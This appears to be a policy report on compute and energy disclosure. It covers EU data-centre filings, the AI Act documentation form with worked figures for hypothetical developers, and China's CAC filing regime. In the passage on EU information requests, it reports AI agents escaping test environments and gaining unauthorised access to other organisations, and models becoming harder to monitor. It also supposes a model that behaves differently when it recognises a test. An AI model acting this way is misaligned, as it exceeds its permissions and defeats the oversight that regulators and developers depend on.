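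Aggregation hides an individual site's figures only when enough sites are included. The regulation withholds averages for any type or size of data centre with fewer than three sites, but it sets no such minimum for national totals. In the first round, Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site, so a national energy total would have been that site's consumption.

### What arrived in the first round

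The Commission hired the consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute to examine the first filings. Their report, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), found that 770 sites had reported by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. They estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which gives a response rate of 35%. The table shows the seven countries with more than 100 estimated sites.

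| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Five other countries supplied nothing, and Estonia sent only ranges, which the contractors could not use.

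The 35% figure is uncertain, though, because the estimate of 2,199 sites relies mainly on Data Center Map, a directory to which operators submit their own listings, and includes sites too small to have to report. Only 608 of the 770 reporting sites were above 500 kW; Germany requires reports from 300 kW. The true response rate could be higher or lower. Without an EU-wide register of operators, officials can't calculate it or list the sites that failed to file.

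Some of the gaps came from governments. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late. Others came from colocation data centres, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling while customers install their own machines. These operators often don't have their customers' figures, or have agreed by contract to keep them confidential.

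The sites that did report filled in most of the fields. About 3% of the entries for total energy use were blank or otherwise invalid, as were 6% for installed IT power and 9% for water. The temperature of waste heat had the highest share of invalid entries, at 27%.

The bigger problem was entries that couldn't be true. In one test, the European Commission's contractors divided each site's energy use by its installed power to get the number of hours it would have had to run at full load. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result means at least one of the two entries is wrong. This test flagged 183 sites, including some with implausibly low results. After similar tests on three other ratios, the contractors judged 76.8% of the sites reliable. They called the data on power density "not fully satisfactory" and advised caution in drawing conclusions from it.

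Large errors distorted the averages. Mean installed IT power was 17,075 kW per site, but the median was only 1,287 kW. Multiplied by the roughly 720 sites with a valid entry, the mean gives more than 12 GW. That is about the capacity that InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives for all the EU's data centres in 2025. Yet mean energy use was 19.8 GWh a year, equivalent to a steady draw of 2.3 MW per site. Some operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts, and the contractors list confusion over units among the possible causes.

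Officials can find such errors without visiting the site because the form has separate fields for power and energy. But the Commission's software did not check entries as operators entered them. Most of the 71 people polled at one of the contractors' workshops rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. The contractors recommended automatic warnings for implausible values, and clearer definitions that are the same in every country. In April 2026 the Commission was still citing about 770 sites and considered about 80% of the data reliable, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026).

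### What an AI regulator could learn from the reports

If one of Birch's 75 MW sites is in Spain and runs at full power all year, it uses 75 MW × 8,760 hours = 657 GWh. If its chips perform like Calder's, each sustains 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second on 1.5 kW, or 8.4 × 10^17 operations per kilowatt-hour. The site could then perform about 5.5 × 10^26 operations in the year, more than five times the American reporting threshold for a single training run. An official can make this estimate even if Birch has never declared a model.

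The estimate depends on the type of chip, however, and the form has no field for it. If Birch's chips were twice as efficient, the figure would double. The nearest field is server capacity, which is the sum of the servers' scores on a standard performance test called SERT. Operators can look up the scores by the part number of a server's central processor, but AI training runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). The contractors concede that the measure may not capture the performance of GPU servers. Operators also have to report server capacity only for servers installed since the regulation took effect.

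Other fields offer indirect clues. DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, notes in its *Proposal for the draft EU sustainability rating scheme for data centres* (2025) that sites with specialised AI-type hardware may show different patterns on the usual sustainability measures. An official could look for a very high load in a small computer room, or for high energy use with little data traffic. Low traffic is a weak clue, because a chatbot's text answers also use little bandwidth, but it would help to distinguish a training site from one that streams video. But the European Commission's contractors suggest reconsidering whether traffic data should remain compulsory, since none of the four efficiency ratios uses it. Operators have also asked for simpler traffic fields and fewer questions about customers' equipment.

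The form also doesn't identify the customers using the machines, only the data centre's owner and operator. Of the sites that reported, 54% were colocation centres and another 16% were co-hosting centres, where customers rent the operator's equipment. Colocation operators may even collect their customers' figures anonymously. If Calder rented a hall in Frankfurt, its name would not appear in the filing, and its energy use would be combined with the other tenants'.

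The reports also have no field showing what the machines were used for. The 657 GWh at Birch's site could have gone into five large training runs, hundreds of small ones, or answering users' questions. The EU separately requires some developers to report each model's energy use, which would provide some of this information.

The reports also arrive late and do not show changes within the year. A training run that ended in March 2026 would be part of an annual total due in May 2027. If installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, so a site that grew from 50 to 100 MW on 1 July would be reported at about 75 MW.

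Even so, the filings would be useful as a list of sites to ask about. The database would give each site's municipality, operator and approximate size, and an official with an open-ended power under some other law could then ask the operator who rents the machines. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has access to every filing, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the AI Office may use the filings for this purpose. The list would also be missing many sites in Ireland and Sweden.

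### Whether the public should see the figures for each site

The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about each site, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. In December 2023 the Commission circulated draft rules under which the database would publish only aggregates. Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording for a new article that would make all information on individual sites confidential. The final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word.

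The article obliges the Commission and the member states to keep each site's information confidential, and classifies it as affecting the commercial interests of owners and operators, a ground on which EU law lets authorities refuse requests for documents. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes DIGITALEUROPE's concern about access requests "from competitors and NGOs". The two groups did the research that Schmidt and Joyner published, so the two accounts are not independent, but anyone can repeat the comparison of texts on which they rest.

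The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an unnamed official said that the final text reflected the comments the Commission received. These statements are compatible with the lobbying account, because the first draft already limited what the database would publish, and the amendment also blocked people from getting the rest on request.

Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the clause.

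The clause also fits awkwardly with the directive, because it binds public authorities but not operators, who must still publish. The European Commission's draft of its next regulation (2026) again described the directive as requiring operators to publish. But most member states had not written the directive into national law by August 2024, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024). In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep site data confidential.

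Publishing each site's figures would show people who live near a data centre how much it draws from the electricity grid and water supply they share, which national totals can't do. It would also help researchers. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who estimates the environmental footprint of AI, told Schmidt and Joyner that he has had to rely mostly on aggregated data. More people could also check the figures, so a local journalist or a rival operator would quickly notice a small site listed at a thousand times its real power.

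Operators answer that the figures are commercially sensitive, and they have a point about some of them. Energy use divided by installed power shows roughly how full a site is, which a competitor could exploit when bidding for the same customers. In a colocation centre with one large tenant, the total also reveals a good deal about that tenant's business. Sources close to the Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner of a worry that operators might stop reporting altogether if their data became public. The response to the first round was poor even with secrecy in force, but it might have been worse without it.

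The security argument is a much weaker defence of the whole clause, which mentions only commercial interests. It is strongest for the fields on backup power and cooling, because a saboteur could use them to work out how many failures a site could withstand. Annual energy and water totals would reveal far less. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argues that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. That would protect the sensitive fields without hiding the rest, but it would mean much more work for national offices, many of which haven't managed to collect the data. It would take less work to publish every site's energy and water totals by default and let an operator apply for an exception.

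On 21 September 2026 the Commission announced that it would publish a little more, in the form of a public label for each site, unless Parliament or the Council objected within two months. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label grades power usage effectiveness (PUE) from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9) and does the same for water efficiency. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. InfoCom reports that a site's total electricity use will not be published and that everything not on the label remains confidential. Since PUE is the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy used by its IT equipment, a 1 MW site and a 150 MW site can both get an A.

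Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to adopt minimum performance standards, now under consultation, in the second quarter of 2027. Operators whose sites might fail the standards would then have a reason to misreport their figures, and inspectors would need electricity bills or meter readings to catch entries that are false but consistent with one another.

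## The European Union's documentation form for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the Union to document how they made the model and how much data, computing and electricity they used. The EU's data-centre reports, required under a separate law, cover buildings but not the models that run in them.

### From the Act to the form

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the subjects the documentation must cover, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, its training data, the compute and time used for training, and energy use. The annex sets no units or level of precision, so one company could give an exact figure and another a rough description. Annex XII is a shorter list of what the developer must give to firms that build the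 model into their own AI systems.

Part of Annex XI applies only to models with "systemic risk", a class for the most advanced models, whose risks could significantly affect the EU market. Developers of these models must also document how they tested them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposal.

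The detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice that the EU published on 10 July 2025. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains the commitments on documentation and has the *Model Documentation Form* as its appendix. Signatories promise to have documented everything on the form by the time they put a model on the EU market, although they may keep the information in another format.

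A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company has to explain its measures to the AI Office, for instance by analysing the gaps between them and the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. In practice, the form is therefore also a benchmark for companies that don't use it.

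Developers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and have no systemic risk. Developers do not have to complete the form for a model that is not on the EU market, so Calder would not need one for Heron Mini while using the model only inside the company.

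### What developers enter

The form begins with a date and version number, because developers must update it and keep old versions until ten years after the model reached the market. Developers give their legal name, the model's unique name and its release dates worldwide and in the EU. If they made the model by modifying an earlier one, they also name the earlier model. Another field is for proof of authenticity, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. An evaluator who later receives the files could use the hash to confirm that they belong to the model described in the form.

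The developer gives a general description of the model's architecture in about 20 words and explains the main design choices in about 100. The developer also ticks which kinds of input and output the model handles (text, images, audio, video), gives the maximum size of each, and states the number of parameters. Other fields cover the model's distribution channels, licence, acceptable use policy and intended uses. Only firms that build on the model receive the descriptions of the hardware, software and tools they need to run it.

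For the training process, the developer describes the main steps, the methods and what the model is designed to optimise for, in about 400 words, and explains its key decisions in another 200. The data fields start with tick boxes for six sources, including web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The developer then gives the amount of data and describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data and how it looked for illegal content and bias. (A separate duty to publish a summary of training data has its own template.)

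The final groups are almost entirely numerical. They cover the time, compute and energy used for training, with a note on how the developer measured compute and energy. They also include the compute needed to run the finished model, benchmarked on a task the developer chooses.

The form combines itemised and summary disclosure. The recommended lengths of the written answers meant for the AI Office total about 2,700 words, so an official reading them would depend on the developer's choice of detail. The numerical fields leave the developer much less choice.

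The form has no field for the location or owner of the training cluster, the cloud provider, or where the developer stores the weights. It also has none for security measures, test results or internal use. Developers must give training time both in calendar days and in days of use of a named chip, so the form does include the type of chip, which the EU's data-centre reports lack.

### Heron's entries, for three kinds of reader

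Developers must give the most precise figures to the AI Office. They report the number of parameters, the amount of data, the training compute and the energy used to at least two significant figures, and training time to at least one. National authorities, which supervise many of the AI systems built on these models, get less precise versions of most entries. Of these figures, firms that build on a model get only the number of parameters, given as a range.

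Suppose Calder decides to sell Heron in Europe. Heron has 2.2 trillion parameters, and Calder trained it on 23 trillion tokens, the short chunks into which developers split text. Its cluster of 100,000 chips ran for 100 days at 150 megawatts. Calder would owe the following figures:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.2 × 10^12 | more than 1 trillion | more than 1 trillion |
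| Training data | 2.3 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | nothing |
| Training time | 1 × 10^2 days; 1 × 10^7 chip-days of a named type | 3–6 months | nothing |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | nothing |
| Energy for training | 3.6 × 10^5 MWh | 3.6 × 10^5 MWh | nothing |

The ranges for the number of parameters run from "1–500M" to ">1T", so a national authority cannot tell from the entry how far above one trillion a model is. The order of magnitude for compute is also ambiguous, because the form does not specify how to round. If Calder rounds down to a power of ten, 10^26 stands for any amount from 10^26 up to 10^27. If it rounds to the nearest power of ten, 10^26 stands for roughly 0.3 to 3 × 10^26. By the second method, a developer that used 6 × 10^24 operations would enter 10^25, and a national official could not tell from the entry whether the model had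 crossed the threshold for systemic risk.

Rounding keeps Calder's exact figures out of up to 27 national offices, most of which don't need them. But national authorities receive the energy figure on the form at full precision, which undoes much of the protection. Calder's chips perform about 8.4 × 10^17 operations per kilowatt-hour, so 3.6 × 10^8 kWh implies 3.0 × 10^26 operations, the figure that Calder had rounded. An official who did not know the type of chip might be wrong by a factor of about two, which is still much better than a factor of ten.

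### Estimating training compute

The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their theoretical maximum speed (H) and the average share of that speed they reached (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Calder's chips reach 35% of a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, so the formula gives Heron's familiar 3.0 × 10^26 operations.

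The architecture method starts from the model. For many large language models, compute is about six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Heron's figures give 6 × 2.2 × 10^12 × 2.3 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26 operations. The formula holds only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token, the result would be about ten times too high.

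The AI Office can check Calder's compute entry against either the parameters and tokens or the chip-days, since the form includes all three. It can also use the energy figure. To pass Heron off as a model below 10^25 operations, Calder would have to falsify most of the form's numbers consistently. The hardware check is imprecise, though, because chip-days need only one significant figure. An entry of 1 × 10^7 could mean anything from 9.5 million to 15 million chip-days, or 2.9 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Heron's cluster is in Ohio, so there would be no EU data-centre report to compare the energy figure with.

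A developer may use any estimation method that, in its own best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. Heron's true compute could therefore be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The margin is for deciding whether a model crosses one of the Act's thresholds, and the form has no tolerance of its own, but a second significant figure is of little use if the first may be wrong. The margin matters more near the 10^25 threshold, because a developer that estimated 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might really have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed it.

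The share of maximum speed is easy to get wrong. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. If Calder used that figure instead of its measured 35%, it would report 4.3 × 10^26, which is 43% too high and well outside the margin. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so an official could at least find the error.

The definition of training compute can change the result far more than the arithmetic. For models that may have systemic risk, the Act uses cumulative compute, and under the guidelines developers should generally include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If the developer starts from existing weights, it must add the compute that produced them. In the EU, Birch could therefore not stay below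 a threshold by splitting one model's training into two runs, as it might have under the American proposal.

Developers may leave out compute for safety tests, for failed experiments and for exploratory research that only taught their engineers something. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one. Heron Mini is such a case. Suppose Heron generated 3 trillion tokens of private training data for it, and Heron Mini has 100 billion parameters:

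| What Calder counts | Running total (operations) |
|---|---|
| Training Heron Mini itself | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Adding the generation of its data by Heron | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Adding the training of Heron | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The middle total applies under the guidelines. If Calder put Heron Mini on the EU market, the model would be presumed under the Act to have systemic risk, although its own training used less than a fifth of the threshold compute. If Calder made the synthetic data public, it could leave out the compute used to generate that data, and the total for the same model would fall to 1.8 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because developers may not be able to distinguish synthetic data from other public data.

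### How the form reaches officials

Developers must offer the relevant parts of the form to firms that build on the model and answer their reasonable follow-up questions, usually within 14 days. They keep the form ready for the AI Office, publish contact details for requests, and provide it only when the office asks. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office and can get only what is strictly necessary for their supervision.

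According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 91*, as amended in July 2026, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information, specify what information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawyers may answer on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answer.

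Article 91 also lets the Commission request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. This power is wider than the form's introduction suggests, which limits requests to items from the form. The chapter's commitments also mention additional information, and the Act takes precedence over a voluntary code in any case.

The AI Office's power to request information is limited by its purpose. The office could ask where Calder keeps Heron's weights, because the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A request for a list of every cluster Calder owns would be harder to justify, because the list would not be relevant to any duty in the Act. The office could ask which cluster Calder used to train Heron, to check the compute figure, but the answer would not reveal a second cluster in Norway.

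Until the AI Office asks for the form, it cannot check whether the entries for parameters, tokens and compute contradict each other. The threat of a fine gives developers some reason to be careful, but routine reporting would let the AI Office compare models before it had grounds to suspect any of them.

Under Article 52, developers must notify the Commission, without waiting to be asked, within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, this includes models still in development. The AI Office should therefore know that Heron exists before Calder releases it, and can then request the details.

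### The narrative Model Report

Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter also commit to writing a Model Report for each systemic-risk model. This report is much longer than the documentation form and is almost entirely summary disclosure. The company describes the model's abilities and expected uses, the risks it has identified, the tests it has run and the safeguards it has added. It then explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

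The report is one result of a wider process, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes measure by measure. Signatories write a framework with tiers of risk and criteria for accepting them, and give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of confirming it. For each model, they develop scenarios of what could go wrong, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They also give independent evaluators free access to the model.

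Developers normally have to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market, but they provide the form only on request. The office therefore has to ask for the form, even though its figures could be checked with simple arithmetic and the report is harder to check. The practical reason is that the form applies to every general-purpose model, including many small ones that the office has no reason to study, while the report applies only to the most advanced.

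The Model Report can cover things that the form has no field for. If Heron behaved differently whenever it seemed to recognise a test, Calder could describe the behaviour, how it tried to reproduce it and why it thought the safeguards would still work. Calder would also have to describe how it uses Heron to develop other models, which might lead an official to ask about Heron Mini. But the developer chooses which tests to describe and how to word the conclusions. Calder and a rival could both call the risk of a cyberattack "low" after running quite different tests, and an official would have to read both reports closely to find out.

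### What the AI Office has asked for

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office held informal "technical compliance dialogues" in which developers explained how they assess and reduce risks. It still regards these as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

It used those powers within the month. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he has seen such exchanges from the companies' side. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United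 States, Europe and Asia had received them.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

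Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a "simple request" from the AI Office about an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. Under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply the information requested", so these requests were binding despite the title.

The next round was about incidents. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for more. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had happened,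 where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Developers of systemic-risk models must already report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told journalists in Lisbon that the reports had not given the Commission an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Because the incident reports did not give the Commission a reliable count, it used its open-ended power to ask for one.

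The legal basis for going further is uncertain. The Act exempts models that developers use only for research and development before release, and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

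### Capacity to check the answers

The Commission says it has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs for enforcement, but its announcement doesn't include staff numbers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The office has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on models. Like the employee channel suggested for the American rule, these could reveal omissions.

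Hands-on testing was a weak point as recently as May 2026, when regulators depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model specialised in cybersecurity. Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

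*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, explicitly lets the European Commission require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand all the access the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint independent experts, after checking whether they had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments.

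An evaluator with Heron's weights could count its parameters exactly and confirm its architecture, but couldn't determine from the weights how many operations, how much data or how much energy Calder used in training. To verify those amounts, the AI Office would need chip logs, cloud invoices or electricity bills. It could request them as additional information, but it would need staff who know how to read them.

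Uuk reports that in November several civil society groups wrote to the EU's heads of government about this problem. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Their case on compute is good, because nothing published about the first requests suggests that the office has asked for the records that would expose false but consistent entries.

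### Comparing models with fields that age

Fixed fields should make models comparable. Every developer reports compute in operations and energy in megawatt-hours, so an official could put twenty forms in a spreadsheet and see which model used the most of either. With narrative reports, the official would first have to work out whether the companies were describing the same thing.

The form allows only rough comparisons of compute between companies. Suppose a rival reports 4.0 × 10^26 operations against Heron's 3.0 × 10^26. If each figure can be off by up to 30%, the rival's true figure lies between 2.8 and 5.2 × 10^26 and Heron's between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^26, so Calder may have used more. The ranges stop overlapping only when one reported figure is nearly twice the other. The figures are precise enough to sort models into size classes or to notice one company pulling far ahead, but not to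 rank close competitors.

Other numerical fields are even harder to compare. The developer chooses the task and hardware used to benchmark the compute needed to run the model, so two entries may describe different work. It also decides what counts as training time, and one company might include fine-tuning while another counts only pre-training. The Act allows the Commission to set the measurement methods in a further legal act, but until it does, each developer explains its own methods.

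The Commission's own statements support the objection that fixed fields date quickly. It says a precise and exhaustive list of what counts as training compute is impossible because methods change too fast, and it warns that its list of exclusions may change too. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Some fields already fit a particular way of training best. The form's example of a training process is a single pass over a large body of text followed by fine-tuning on human preferences. A developer that trains its model mainly by having it attempt software tasks and scoring the results would have no obvious unit for its "number of data points". The form also has no fields for outside testers, monitoring or escapes, which the AI Office asked about in the safety questions it sent in August and November.

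This is a reason to keep the open-ended power alongside the list, but not to drop the list. The recent questions covered new subjects, but a model's size and the electricity used to train it will still be worth knowing in five years. The Commission can also change its guidelines at any time because they are not binding, and it can amend Annex XI, more slowly, without a new vote on the whole Act.

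However, each revision would make new entries incomparable with old ones. If the Commission decided next year to count the training of parent models, Heron Mini's entry would rise about twentyfold, from 1.5 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26, without any change to the model. This would be hard to correct afterwards because the form has only a single compute figure. If developers entered a separate figure for each stage, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, the AI Office could recalculate old totals under a new definition. IBM has already published a figure for each stage for one of its models, so a large developer can evidently keep such records.

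## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must send its documents to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and let officials test the model by asking it questions. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, sees a developer's documentation form only on request. The CAC also polices online speech, and much of what it asks for relates to that job.

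### Two filings for one chatbot

The older filing procedure began in March 2022 with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Within 10 working days of starting a service, providers must report their name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text they propose to publish. Because the deadline falls after the launch, the rule reads like a requirement to register rather than to get permission.

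Rules from late 2022 extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term that largely overlaps with generative AI. The generative AI measures that took effect in August 2023 refer to the same algorithm registry and, as written, add almost nothing to that duty.

In practice, the CAC set up a second and much harder procedure alongside the first. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. A company normally starts with the algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. If its product generates content for the public, it must then also complete what lawyers call the large-model filing. It submits documents to the provincial office of the CAC and opens test accounts so that officials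 can try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again.

Both procedures are still in force. According to the China chapter of the guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Fangda Partners, a generative product needs both filings, while a product with no generative functions needs only the algorithm filing.

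Local offices of the CAC handle a lighter procedure, called registration, for apps that only call a model another company has already filed. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, provincial offices pass large-model filings to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service that completes the process, and this number serves as the company's approval.

The duty to file depends on who uses a model, not on how much compute went into it. A Chinese company in Calder's position would have to file a small model that chats with the public, but not a far larger one that only its own engineers use. It is unclear whether the duty covers products sold to other businesses. Some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and have required filings for a few of these products.

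### The published entry and the confidential file

The CAC first made algorithm filings public in August 2022, when it released 30. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that a typical entry was a single page of short answers under six headings. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed this.

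More recent entries aren't much more detailed. Alibaba, which runs the search app Quark, has published its filing text for Quark's health assistant. Under "basic principle", Alibaba says that it trained a large model on massive amounts of medical data, and that the assistant works out what the user wants, generates an answer and filters it for safety. Under "operating mechanism", it says that the assistant opens when someone types a medical term into the search box. Alibaba does not name a dataset or give any figures.

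Officials get much more information. Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out how much, and Bit Wise lists the main attachments to the large-model filing.

| | Published | For officials only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Short descriptions, including the algorithm's basic principle and how it operates | Name and source of each training dataset; whether inputs include biometric or other personal data; self-assessment report |
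| Large-model filing | Service, company, province, filing number, date | Self-assessment report; service agreement; rules for labelling data; list of blocked keywords; test questions; test accounts |

The dataset field is itemised disclosure, since the provider must enter every open-source and self-built dataset by name. The self-assessment is closer to summary disclosure. In 2022 nobody outside the process knew what the self-assessment had to contain, and Sheehan and Du thought it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They also noted that the registry did not give the government the algorithms' code, contrary to a common belief.

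Neither account mentions a field for training compute, chips or the location of a cluster. Developers may disclose some of this in the self-assessment or in talks with officials, but the published entries would not help anyone estimate a model's size.

### What the national standard tests

The Standardization Administration of China has since spelled out much of what a safety assessment should include. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, is meant to support filing as well as testing. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from subversion of the state to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven are harms to individuals, and two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such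 as medicine.

The company, or an outside evaluator, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The evaluator also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Many of the questions it should answer deal with China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and refresh the question banks monthly.

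At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this rate to the model's raw output, before any filtering. Because the rate is an average across all subjects, a model tested on exactly 2,000 questions could give prohibited answers to all 50 on ethnic hatred and still score 97.5%, provided it got everything else right.

Training data must meet separate pass rates. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks the data again after collection. In the final assessment, people read at least 4,000 random items of each kind of data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the total, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

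A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how common a problem is, even in an enormous dataset. If 4% of items were bad, the sample would usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But it is unlikely to include rare items. If one document in every 100,000 described how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 4% (1 − 0.99999^4000). The software would probably scan some of these documents, but it checks for the listed risks, and none of the 31 is specifically about help with weapons or hacking. Officials could try to classify such content under national security or the general item on unlawful material.

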